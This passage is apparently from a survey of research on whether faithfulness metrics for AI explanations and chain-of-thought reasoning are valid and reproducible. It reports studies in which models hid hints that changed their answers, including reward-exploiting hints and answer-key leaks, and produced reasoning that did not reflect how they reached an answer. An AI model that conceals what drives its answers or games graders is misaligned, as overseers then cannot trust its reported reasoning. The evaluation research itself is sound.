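Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents one attempt each at reproducing 100 papers from another conference, NeurIPS 2025. The best agent reproduced 41 per cent of papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models, and the best result without code was 15 per cent. These figures reflect the agents' limits at least as much as the papers' reproducibility. Failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their computing budget on average, and none of the agents ran on the strongest models of 2026. For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by Raff that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 per cent) without the authors' code.

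Few of these studies concern trustworthiness metrics. Only one of the 26 ReproNLP evaluations involved explanations. In it, people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how much they covered, and the results had medium reproducibility. None of the 26 tested whether a model's stated reasoning was faithful or its confidence calibrated. BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models, invited reproductions of interpretability research, with submissions due by 31 July 2026. The organisers say such work often has nowhere to appear. No results from this call seem to be public yet.

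There is therefore no replication rate for trustworthiness metrics, only individual cases. These include the dispute over attention and the test that plants cues in questions, which researchers have repeated on open models. In another case, a second team repeated a study of written reasoning and found much the same trend, but ended up doubting the metric.

### Does a larger model reason less faithfully?

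Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer or accompanies an answer that was already settled. They cut the reasoning short, or inserted a mistake into it, and recorded how often the final answer changed. Most of these tests used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, a rough measure of its size. The written reasoning changed the answer to more than 60 per cent of a set of algebra problems, but to fewer than 10 per cent of the questions in three sets on school science.

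Running the full tests on many models would have been expensive, so for a comparison of model sizes Lanham and colleagues used a simpler score. They asked each question twice, once with written reasoning and once without, and counted matching answers:

U(M, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[NoCoT(M, x) = CoT(M, x)]

M is the model, D is the set of questions, |D| is their number, and the sum runs over every question x. NoCoT is the model's answer without written reasoning, and CoT is its answer with it. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A score of 0.8 means the reasoning left 80 per cent of the answers unchanged, which Lanham and colleagues treated as a sign of unfaithfulness.

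They justified this shortcut by saying that it predicted the results of the full tests well, and gave the example that it ranked the eight tasks in much the same order. That ranking came from the 175-billion-parameter model alone. It is a good reason to use the score to compare tasks within one model, but comparing different models is riskier, because they may also differ in accuracy or in how they choose when guessing.

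The models in the comparison ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On most tasks, the share of unchanged answers fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters and then rose again. The 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest share on six of the eight tasks, and a lower share than the largest model on seven. Lanham and colleagues suspected that smaller models could not yet use written reasoning, while the largest often didn't need it. They concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task. If this were right, a hospital that needed trustworthy explanations might have to accept a less accurate model.

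### The repeat on open models

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, investigated whether this trend holds for language models in general. They could not repeat the study exactly because Anthropic had not released the models. Its public interface offered only one model size at the time, and they could not confirm that the original study had used that model. The method also involves inserting text into the model's turn just before it answers, which the interface did not allow.

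They instead assumed the original results were correct and ran the same eight sets of questions on three families of openly available models. The Llama 2 models came in three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. FLAN-T5 and the related FLAN-UL2 ranged from 77 million to 20 billion parameters, and Pythia DPO from 70 million to 2.8 billion.

Bentham and colleagues reproduced the general finding that larger models can score as less faithful, but not the turning point at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Llama 2 rose with size, consistent with the original conclusion, but they rose from the smallest model onward, so any low point must lie below 7 billion. Scores for Pythia DPO formed a V with its lowest point at 1 billion. FLAN-T5 showed no clear pattern on its own, although scores rose once the larger FLAN-UL2 was included. On the ARC-Easy science questions, three FLAN-T5 models of very different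 sizes have identical figures to two decimal places, which looks like an error.

The V shape in the Pythia results is odd, because these models could hardly do the tasks. On ARC-Easy, all six scored between 22.8 and 28.6 per cent with written reasoning, and guessing would score about 25. The smallest model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on every question. Under the original interpretation, this would mean it had settled on its answers before it started to reason, even though it was guessing.

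### Correcting for a favourite letter

This happened because some weak models pick the same letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues used a version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in which the correct option was always A. The smallest Pythia model answered every question correctly without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 26 per cent when they shuffled the options.

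A model that nearly always picks A will nearly always give matching answers, which has nothing to do with its reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues measured how often each model kept the same letter when they shuffled the options and asked again, both times without written reasoning:

N(M, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[NoCoT(M, x) = NoCoT(M, x̃)]

Here x̃ is question x with its options in a new order. The corrected score divides the original one by this normaliser:

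Normalised unfaithfulness = U(M, D) / N(M, D)

Two invented models show the effect. Both have a raw score of 0.8, so written reasoning leaves 80 per cent of their answers unchanged. The first also keeps the same letter 80 per cent of the time after a shuffle, so its corrected score is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.0, and its attachment to certain letters could account for all of the apparent unfaithfulness. The second keeps its letter only 30 per cent of the time, which gives 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67. Letter preference explains much less of its score. (The corrected score is a ratio and can exceed 1.)

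With this correction, the high scores of the weakest models dropped and the Pythia V became much shallower, while the rise in Llama 2 remained. The corrected score was also closely linked to accuracy, and more accurate models tended to appear less faithful. Bentham and colleagues plotted each model's score on each set of questions against its accuracy and fitted a straight line. The line accounted for 2.5 per cent of the variation in the raw score (R² = 0.025) and 74 per cent in the corrected score (R² = 0.740).

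### Does the correction build in accuracy?

Some of that link may come from the normaliser. If a model knows every answer and chooses among four options, a random shuffle returns the correct option to its old letter 25 per cent of the time, so the model's normaliser is 0.25. If reasoning never changes its answers, its raw score is 1 and its corrected score is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A model that always picks A also has a raw score of 1, but its normaliser is 1, so its corrected score is 1. Dividing by the normaliser thus raises the scores of capable models relative to those of weak ones, regardless of how faithful either is. Bentham and colleagues' results fit this, since larger models kept the same letter less often after a shuffle and the same answer more often.

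The normaliser can't fully explain the link, because the link also appears without it. In a separate test, Bentham and colleagues gave each model the options in one order when it answered directly and in another when it reasoned first, then checked whether it chose the same option. On ARC-Easy, the smallest Pythia model's score fell from 100 to 25 per cent, which is what guessing would produce. The largest Llama 2 model's score fell only slightly, from 91.9 to 89.2 per cent. Across all the results, R² with accuracy was 0.862, higher than with the normaliser. Bentham and colleagues still preferred the normalised score as their main measure, because this test changes the order of the options and adds reasoning at the same time.

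Accuracy keeps reappearing in the results because two correct answers to the same question always match. The largest Llama 2 model was right on 92.35 per cent of the ARC-Easy questions without reasoning and 91.80 per cent with it, so it must have been right both times on at least 84.15 per cent (92.35 + 91.80 − 100). Its raw score could not have been lower than that, whatever its written reasoning was like. The raw score therefore depended partly on accuracy, but this was hard to see because weak models also scored high by favouring certain answer letters.

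A correlation with accuracy alone wouldn't refute the metric, since Lanham and colleagues had predicted that capable models would rely less on written reasoning. But a model can do without written reasoning and still not misreport its reasoning. An accountant who can add a column of figures in their head may still write out the working, and it may be an honest account of what they did. Lanham and colleagues wrote that reasoning produced after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and they listed the lack of any independent view of the model's real reasoning as a key limitation.

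The score may still help test whether written reasoning affects a model's answers to hard questions, or compare models of similar accuracy. But it is a poor basis for ranking models of different ability by faithfulness, which is how the original study used it. A successful replication can therefore expose an invalid metric. The journal that published the paper by Bentham and colleagues gave it a "Reproducibility Certification", so a simple tally might count the case as a success for the original metric.

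Rodrigues and colleagues recreated six systems from a competition in understanding arguments, according to a 2021 review by Belz and colleagues. One score matched the original exactly, the other five were within 0.036, and the ranking was identical. When they ran the systems on a corrected version of the benchmark's dataset, without the accidental clues in the original, the scores fell sharply. The original scores had been reproducible partly because both sets of runs used data containing the same clues.

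It is still unknown whether the smaller Anthropic models were biased toward particular answer letters. If they were, the falling side of the original V in the faithfulness score could be partly an artefact. Bentham and colleagues could not check this without access to the models. Anthropic could, if it still has them, by shuffling the answer options and asking the questions again.

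## Testing metrics against known answers

Some researchers test a metric's validity more directly. They create pairs of explanations in which they know, or can safely assume, which one is more faithful, then check whether the metric scores that one higher. The first such tests used explanations that highlight words in the input. Later tests used written reasoning, for which known answers are much harder to construct.

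### Deleting words from a sentence

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion scores mentioned earlier, are the usual metrics for highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them with *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer. Both compare the probability p that the model gives to its original answer before and after a deletion:

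Comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

Sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

In an invented example, a model reads "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. An explanation highlights "superb". Deleting that word lowers the probability to 0.30, and this drop of 0.60 is the comprehensiveness score. Keeping only that word lowers it to 0.85, and this drop of 0.05 is the sufficiency score. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because a small drop means the highlighted words were enough. An explanation that highlighted "plot" would do badly on both. Deleting "plot" might raise the probability to 0.92 (comprehensiveness −0.02), and keeping only "plot" might lower it to 0.50 (sufficiency 0.40). In real tests, the explanation usually ranks every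 word, and testers average the scores over several deletions, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

The standard objection is that deleting a word can leave an unnatural input, such as "The plot drags but the acting is". The model learned from whole sentences, so its confidence may fall partly because the input is strange, and the score can't separate this from the effect of losing an important word. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) warns against judging faithfulness from such inputs and proposes a metric that intervenes on the model's internal activations instead.

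DeYoung and colleagues called their two metrics a reasonable start and left measuring faithfulness to further research. Within three years the metrics were among the most widely used in the field, but nobody had yet measured how often they scored the more faithful explanation higher.

### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of exactly that, which they called diagnosticity:

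D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

F is the metric, u and v are two explanations of the same prediction, u ≻ v means that u is more faithful, and u ≻_F v means that F gives u the better score. Diagnosticity is the probability that the metric ranks a pair correctly. It is 1 for a perfect metric and 0.5 for one that assigns scores at random.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that nobody can be certain u is more faithful while people still dispute how to measure faithfulness. They settle for pairs in which u is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε, and prove that the resulting estimate is within ε of the true value. If fewer than 2 per cent of the pairs are the wrong way round, the estimate is less than two percentage points off. But the proof holds only if the metric does equally well on the chosen pairs and on any others, so it doesn't rule out a misleading estimate from easy pairs.

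The pairs they chose were fairly easy. In each pair, the less faithful explanation gave every word a random importance score, while the more faithful one came from a standard method, such as ranking the words by their gradients. They generated 8,000 pairs for each of two small text classifiers on each of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news stories).

Comprehensiveness was the most accurate metric, ranking 76.7 per cent of pairs correctly for one classifier and 75.5 per cent for the other. Sufficiency ranked 73.6 and 75.1 per cent correctly. Both needed five runs of the model per explanation, whereas two metrics based on correlations needed 87 on average and did no better. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But in about a quarter of the pairs, these metrics rated random highlights at least as good as the output of a real method, which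 is a weak result for such an easy test.

The lowest-scoring metric checked only whether deleting the top word changed the model's answer. Its diagnosticity was 8.1 and 10.5 per cent, far below chance, because the formula counts ties as failures. Deleting one word seldom changes an answer, so the metric usually gave both explanations the same score rather than scoring the wrong one higher.

The test is also partly circular. One of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations scores each word by how far the probability drops when that word is deleted, which is nearly how comprehensiveness works. A metric can do better on the test by resembling the methods it counts as faithful, whether or not they are.

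The good results did not hold up everywhere. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) used a partly different set of tasks and found an average diagnosticity of only 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency. "Soft" versions, which account for how important the explanation rates each word, reached 0.529 and 0.462. The results also varied more between tasks than between explanation methods. A diagnosticity score applies to one metric on particular models, tasks and pairs, so a figure of 76 per cent from one study doesn't transfer to another.

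### Editing facts in a model

Random words can't serve as a bad written explanation the way random scores can serve as a bad set of highlights, because they don't explain anything. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit what a model treats as true. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model so that Rihanna is a researcher, and another so that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first copy, and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is not. They apply the metric to the first copy with each explanation and check whether the faithful one scores higher. A tie counts as half a success, so a metric that never tells the explanations apart gets 0.5.

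The other three tasks follow the same pattern:

- In the counting task, the model says how many items in a list are fruit. One edit turns an apple into an animal and a dog into a fruit, which leaves the total unchanged.
- In the multi-step task, the model works out, for example, whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, who has seven. One copy has Baldwin with three children and the other with four.
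- In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. In the other copy Paris is no longer the capital, so only the fact that it is a city in France is left.

Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics on two open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Four of the metrics come from Lanham and colleagues. Early Answering and Adding Mistakes are the two tests described earlier, though Early Answering here keeps only the first third of the reasoning. Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with dots, and Paraphrasing rewords it. A bigger drop in the model's confidence counts as a sign of faithfulness for the first three but as a sign of unfaithfulness for Paraphrasing, since a faithful explanation should survive a change of wording. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the question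 that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Simulatability measures how much the explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answer.

The table gives the diagnosticity of each metric on three of the tasks, with Qwen first and Gemma second. It leaves out the analogy task, where the edits went wrong.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
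| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| CC-SHAP (reasoning before the answer) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP (explanation after the answer) | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
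| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler Tokens was the only metric to score above 0.5 on every task with both models. Early Answering did well on the two simpler tasks but fell slightly below chance on the multi-step one, where the faithful and unfaithful explanations share most of their steps. The other metrics mostly scored close to chance. For Simulatability this was almost inevitable, because both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer and so help the second model equally.

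Metrics that record the size of a change generally did better than those that record only whether the answer changed. On fact-checking with Qwen, a yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.500, while the graded version scored 0.828.

Small details of a metric's design also affected the results. Filler Tokens originally replaced each character of the reasoning with three dots, producing a very long row. Replacing the whole explanation with just three dots worked better on three of the four tasks. Early Answering often cut the reasoning off mid-sentence, and a version that kept the shortened text grammatical gave more similar results for the two models on every task except the analogies. Both changes make the input less strange, so the old objection to deleting words seems to apply to written reasoning too.

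### How the scoring changed the verdict

In an earlier version of the same paper, from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava reported that all the tested metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. With Gemma, Filler Tokens had a diagnosticity of 0.280 on fact-checking and 0.266 on counting. In the version published that November, the figures were 0.893 and 0.843, and Filler Tokens was the most reliable metric overall.

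Part of the change came from the earlier version counting ties as failures, which is why Simulatability's score on fact-checking with Qwen later rose from 0.013 to 0.501. Ties can't explain the leap for Filler Tokens, because a graded score seldom ties. The likelier cause is how the metric scores a rise in confidence. Suppose replacing the explanation with dots raises the model's confidence in "No" from 0.6 to 0.9. A metric based only on the size of the change would give 0.3, which suggests the explanation was influential, while a signed version would give −0.3, which counts against it. The published paper uses the signed version, and Zaman and Srivastava note that this choice significantly affects the results.

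The choice is sensible, since an explanation that lowers confidence in the answer does not obviously support it. But a change in how a metric treats sign can take it from failing a validation test to winning it, so anyone who cites "Filler Tokens" as validated needs to say which version they mean.

### Whether the edits worked

These results depend on the edits having changed how the model reaches its answer. Zaman and Srivastava checked this indirectly, by testing whether each edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation lower perplexity (meaning it rated the text as more likely) than the unfaithful one. This was true for nearly all fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the analogy edits contradicted very well-known facts about capital cities. Zaman and Srivastava therefore call the analogy results unreliable. Those results include the highest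 diagnosticity in their main results, 0.939 for CC-SHAP with Gemma.

Their main editing method states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The faithful explanation then agrees with a sentence in the prompt and the unfaithful one contradicts it, so a metric might score well by picking up the contradiction, without measuring anything about the model's reasoning. They also tried MEMIT, which rewrites the facts in the model's parameters. It improved the edits for analogies and counting but made those for fact-checking far less successful. The choice of method made no significant difference to diagnosticity except on fact-checking, where the weaker edits make the comparison hard to interpret.

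Low perplexity also shows only that the model assigns high probability to an explanation. An edited model may answer that Rihanna is a lawyer but revert to the original fact when the question is reworded. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their test assumes the edits persist across different wordings and reasoning steps.

They wrote most of the explanations to order, because models' own explanations often failed to mention the edited fact. Using the models' own explanations gave somewhat lower scores, but the difference was not significant. The design also excludes any metric that changes the question and then needs a fresh explanation, since the original pair no longer applies. (In separate work, Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint-based evaluation confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones.)

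### Erasing a reasoning step

Editing can also be the metric itself. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and see how its prediction changes. If the model's answer depended on knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia, erasing that knowledge should affect the answer. The question doesn't change, so this method avoids the problem of unnatural inputs.

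But changing a model's parameters can disturb more than the intended fact, so the metric needs a control, much as a user study needs placebo explanations. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran control tasks in 2026 and found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also raised the score. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the model relied on the step, because some of the increase may come from disturbance that unlearning any text would cause. The metric could still be informative if unlearning real steps raises the score clearly more than the controls do, so the figure to report is that difference rather than the raw score.

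### Labels from human experts

Human judgements can also provide the known answers. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen and colleagues had two experts in language-model reasoning read chains of thought from four models and label each as faithful or unfaithful. For each unfaithful chain, the experts also recorded the main reason and, where possible, the steps responsible. The chains come from ordinary questions, so they are more natural than those produced by an edited model. However, the labels are less certain, because Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human judgements of faithfulness applies to experts too.

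Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared these labels with several automatic metrics. One was the benchmark's own step-removal score, which deletes each step of the reasoning in turn and averages the effect on the answer:

Score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except step i)|

T is the number of steps, and a higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. This is essentially diagnosticity without matched pairs, and an AUROC of 0.5 is again chance.

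The step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.349, so it usually ranked unfaithful chains above faithful ones. Among chains with correct answers, those the experts considered faithful had the lowest average score of any group, 0.230, and unfaithful ones had the highest, 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so deleting one has little effect. A model that has made up reasoning to fit an answer may depend more on the exact text. The score uses the size of each change but ignores its direction, a choice Zaman and Srivastava decided against, so a signed version might behave differently.

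A rule that labels every wrong answer unfaithful had an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any of the metrics, because 69 per cent of the unfaithful chains ended in wrong answers. Among the wrong answers alone, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance. Only an LLM judge beat the rule overall, with an AUROC of 0.782, and it too did worse on wrong answers (0.679) than on right ones (0.830). The judge reads the same text as the experts did, so some of its success may come from applying the same idea of what unfaithful reasoning looks like.

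Angdembay and colleagues accept that the experts probably knew whether each answer was right, which could have influenced the labels. They therefore repeated the test on chains labelled by an intervention. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, hinted at the correct answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. The step-removal score again did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5. They caution that the faithful chains came from questions the model could already answer, where deleting a step should have little effect anyway. The result therefore supports their account of what the score measures more than it confirms the experts' labels.

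### A mistake in the answer key

The reanalysis also found an error in the benchmark's documentation. Each chain has a code from 1 to 4 that records both whether the reasoning was faithful and whether the answer was correct. According to the documentation, codes 1 and 2 meant correct answers and codes 3 and 4 incorrect ones, but in the data it was the other way round. Angdembay and colleagues compared the codes with the answers stored in the same release and found that 679 of the 682 chains with code 3 had correct answers. Someone reported the discrepancy publicly on 9 July 2026, and the maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July.

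The labels and the benchmark's published overall results were unaffected. But anyone who trusted the documentation would have swapped the findings for correct and incorrect answers. The step-removal score was in fact inverted on correct answers (AUROC 0.333) and uninformative on incorrect ones (0.470).

The labels had also changed between versions. The original paper reported 1,183 labelled chains, and the release that Angdembay and colleagues used had 1,303. But the number of unfaithful chains with correct answers fell from 185 to 107, and the share of unfaithful chains that had wrong answers rose from 52 to 69 per cent. The old labels are no longer publicly available, so nobody outside the project can check whether the metrics would have done better against them.

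### Metrics of information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, proposed a set of metrics that don't need a new test for every task. They start from the idea that information in the prompt should reach the answer by way of the written reasoning. In their terms, reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, complete if the prompt adds little once the reasoning is known, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. (Sufficiency here is a different quantity from DeYoung's.) One of their measures of necessity is

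KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ∥ p(A | P) )

P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought, A is the answer, and D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The score compares the model's answer probabilities when it can and cannot see the reasoning. A large difference should mean that the reasoning affected the answer.

To establish a known answer, Jia and colleagues gave models difficult science questions with an added hint and kept the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Four LLM judges then assessed whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4 per cent of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3 per cent, so a good metric should rate Qwen3 as more faithful. The uncertainty-based and gradient-based metrics did, but KL-Nec rated the DeepSeek model as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin.

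Another of their scores, KL-DE, is meant to detect information that bypasses the reasoning. When a model was almost certain of its answers, the score varied with the degree of certainty, which made it hard to interpret. Jia and colleagues reported both failures and made the gradient metrics their main measures, which is more than most papers that introduce metrics do.

The evidence for the gradient metrics is still thin. The test had many questions but only one pair of models, so any metric had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The two models also differ in size and training, not just in how often they acknowledge hints. The gradient measure of necessity sums the influence of every word of the reasoning and divides by the total for the whole text, so longer reasoning tends to score higher, however faithful it is. Testing ten or twenty models and comparing reasoning of similar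 length would be much more persuasive.

### Answers that reveal the computation

The most promising answer keys come from tasks in which the output reveals how the model produced it. For example, if a model is asked to write the capital of Australia backwards and replies "yendyS", it must have used Sydney at some point. If its written reasoning names Canberra, researchers can tell that the reasoning is unfaithful without editing the model or guessing at its inner workings.

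*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduced BonaFide, a benchmark built on this principle. The benchmark has 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks, with automatic labels for whole chains and for individual steps. Most of the established metrics performed close to chance. Many were biased towards one verdict, and they did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, and the best for single steps, a different metric, reached 0.59. Both took a lot of compute to run, and neither did well across settings.

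This is probably the strongest evidence so far against the current faithfulness metrics. It covers more models than Zaman and Srivastava's test, and its labels don't depend on whether an edit worked or on expert opinion. The best metric's AUROC of 0.70 means it ranks three in ten pairs wrongly. It would be somewhat useful for comparing large sets of explanations, but of very little use to an auditor judging a single explanation.

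*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a related design to test models. The model first writes down an intermediate result, such as a completed checklist, and a fixed rule determines which decision follows from it. Even if the model's decision matches the rule, the model may have reached it by a shortcut and filled in the checklist to fit. Researchers therefore change the checklist and see whether the decision changes with it. The stricter of the paper's two scores counts a case as faithful only if the decision matches the rule both before and after the change. A metric that gives high scores to cases that fail after the change would be open to doubt.

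### From constructed cases to natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that success on constructed cases may not carry over to natural ones. The tests use unusual situations, such as a model having just read that Rihanna is a lawyer or having to spell capitals backwards. Unfaithful reasoning about a loan application or a medical question may look nothing like unfaithful reasoning in those situations.

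Angdembay and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this worry is justified. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal activations. For one set of examples, they gave models the correct answer and told them to write a convincing justification. Probes could tell these justifications from real solutions in all seven models, but probes trained on these examples did no better than chance on the expert-labelled chains. Probes trained on the hint examples carried over better, but only partly. Their average AUROC on the expert-labelled chains with wrong answers was 0.616 with Llama and 0.484 with Qwen, trained on the same kind of mathematics problems. Probes are not faithfulness metrics, but a metric developed on edited models could easily fail in the same way.

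An artificial test can still rule metrics out. If a metric can't distinguish an explanation that cites a fact the model has from one that cites a fact it doesn't, there is little reason to trust it on subtler cases. Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement. Failure is stronger evidence, but a metric can also fail because the test is artificial. Early Answering partly measured how a model reacts to half a sentence, and many of the analogy task's labels may have been backwards. A failure is convincing when the metric does badly on several tests with different weaknesses, as most of the established metrics now seem to do. Filler Tokens is harder to judge because it passed Zaman and Srivastava's test, while a closely related score that deletes steps one at a time was inverted relative to the experts' labels.

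Researchers can also make the constructed cases more realistic. *LIBERTy* starts with an explicit model of what causes what and has a language model write matching texts, including CVs for a screening task and patient descriptions for a diagnosis task. Changing one fact about a candidate changes everything in the CV that depends on it, and the result still reads like a CV. Because the researchers control the change, they can measure how much that fact affects a model's decision and compare this with the explanation. So far the method covers explanations that name influential concepts, such as a candidate's age or education, but not chains of thought with many steps.

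## The hint test for written reasoning

Two of the studies above built their answer keys by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. This hint test is also a faithfulness metric, and Zaman and Srivastava note that most claims about unfaithful written reasoning rely on it. Other researchers have reproduced its main result but disagree about how to score the test and what the score means.

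### How the test works

The tester needs a set of multiple-choice questions and, for each one, a hint that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with the hint added.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

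Faithfulness rate = (cases that switched and acknowledged the hint) / (all cases that switched)

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but answers C when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The model passes the hint test if its reasoning mentions the professor, and fails if its reasoning contains only a calculation that ends at C.

The test is attractive because the tester knows one cause of the answer without looking inside the model. Only the hint changed, so the hint presumably caused the switch. (A model that was wavering between B and C might have switched anyway, so some of the kept cases may be accidents.)

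### The early results

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their explanations never mentioned it, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. (Barez and colleagues also describe the 36 per cent as the share of answers that changed, which is a different quantity.)

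*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test, using six kinds of hint, to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises two further findings: chains that failed to acknowledge the hint were longer than chains that acknowledged it, and models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

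Zaman and Srivastava got similar results from three small open models. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it.

### One set of answers, three scores

Young ran the test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 academic questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a written hint. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored those same cases in three ways:

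- A keyword search looked for 38 patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested. It counted 74.4 per cent of the cases as faithful.
- A two-stage pipeline accepted everything the keyword search had found and sent the rest to a panel of three LLM judges. It counted 82.6 per cent as faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case by itself and counted 69.7 per cent as faithful.

The keyword search's overall figure of 74.4 per cent is doubtful, because Young's results for each type of hint, weighted by the number of cases, give 81.9 per cent. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet match the published case counts exactly, so the comparison between those two is safer.

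The gap between those two depends heavily on the hint. In the table, C stands for whichever wrong answer the hint pointed to.

| Hint | What the prompt tells the model | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list C as the answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
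| Grader | The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed C | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's hint, the pipeline and Sonnet both accepted 1,095 cases and both rejected 54. The pipeline alone accepted another 883, and Sonnet alone accepted another 2.

Raw agreement = (1,095 + 54) / 2,034 = 0.565

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The pipeline accepted 97.2 per cent of the cases and Sonnet 53.9 per cent. If they had decided independently at those rates, they would still have agreed more than half the time:

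Expected agreement = (0.972 × 0.539) + (0.028 × 0.461) = 0.537

Cohen's kappa measures how far actual agreement exceeds the agreement expected by chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible excess. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Kappa = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

Sonnet was mostly applying a much stricter standard than the pipeline to the same text, so the kappa of 0.06 understates how closely the two methods were related. Given how often each method accepted a case, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064, even if the pipeline had accepted every case that Sonnet accepted. Sonnet also rejected 54 of the 56 cases that the pipeline rejected.

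For the grader hint, the two methods' overall rates were only 2.9 points apart, but the methods disagreed about 543 of the 2,829 cases. This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to use the test on individual explanations.

### Mention and dependence

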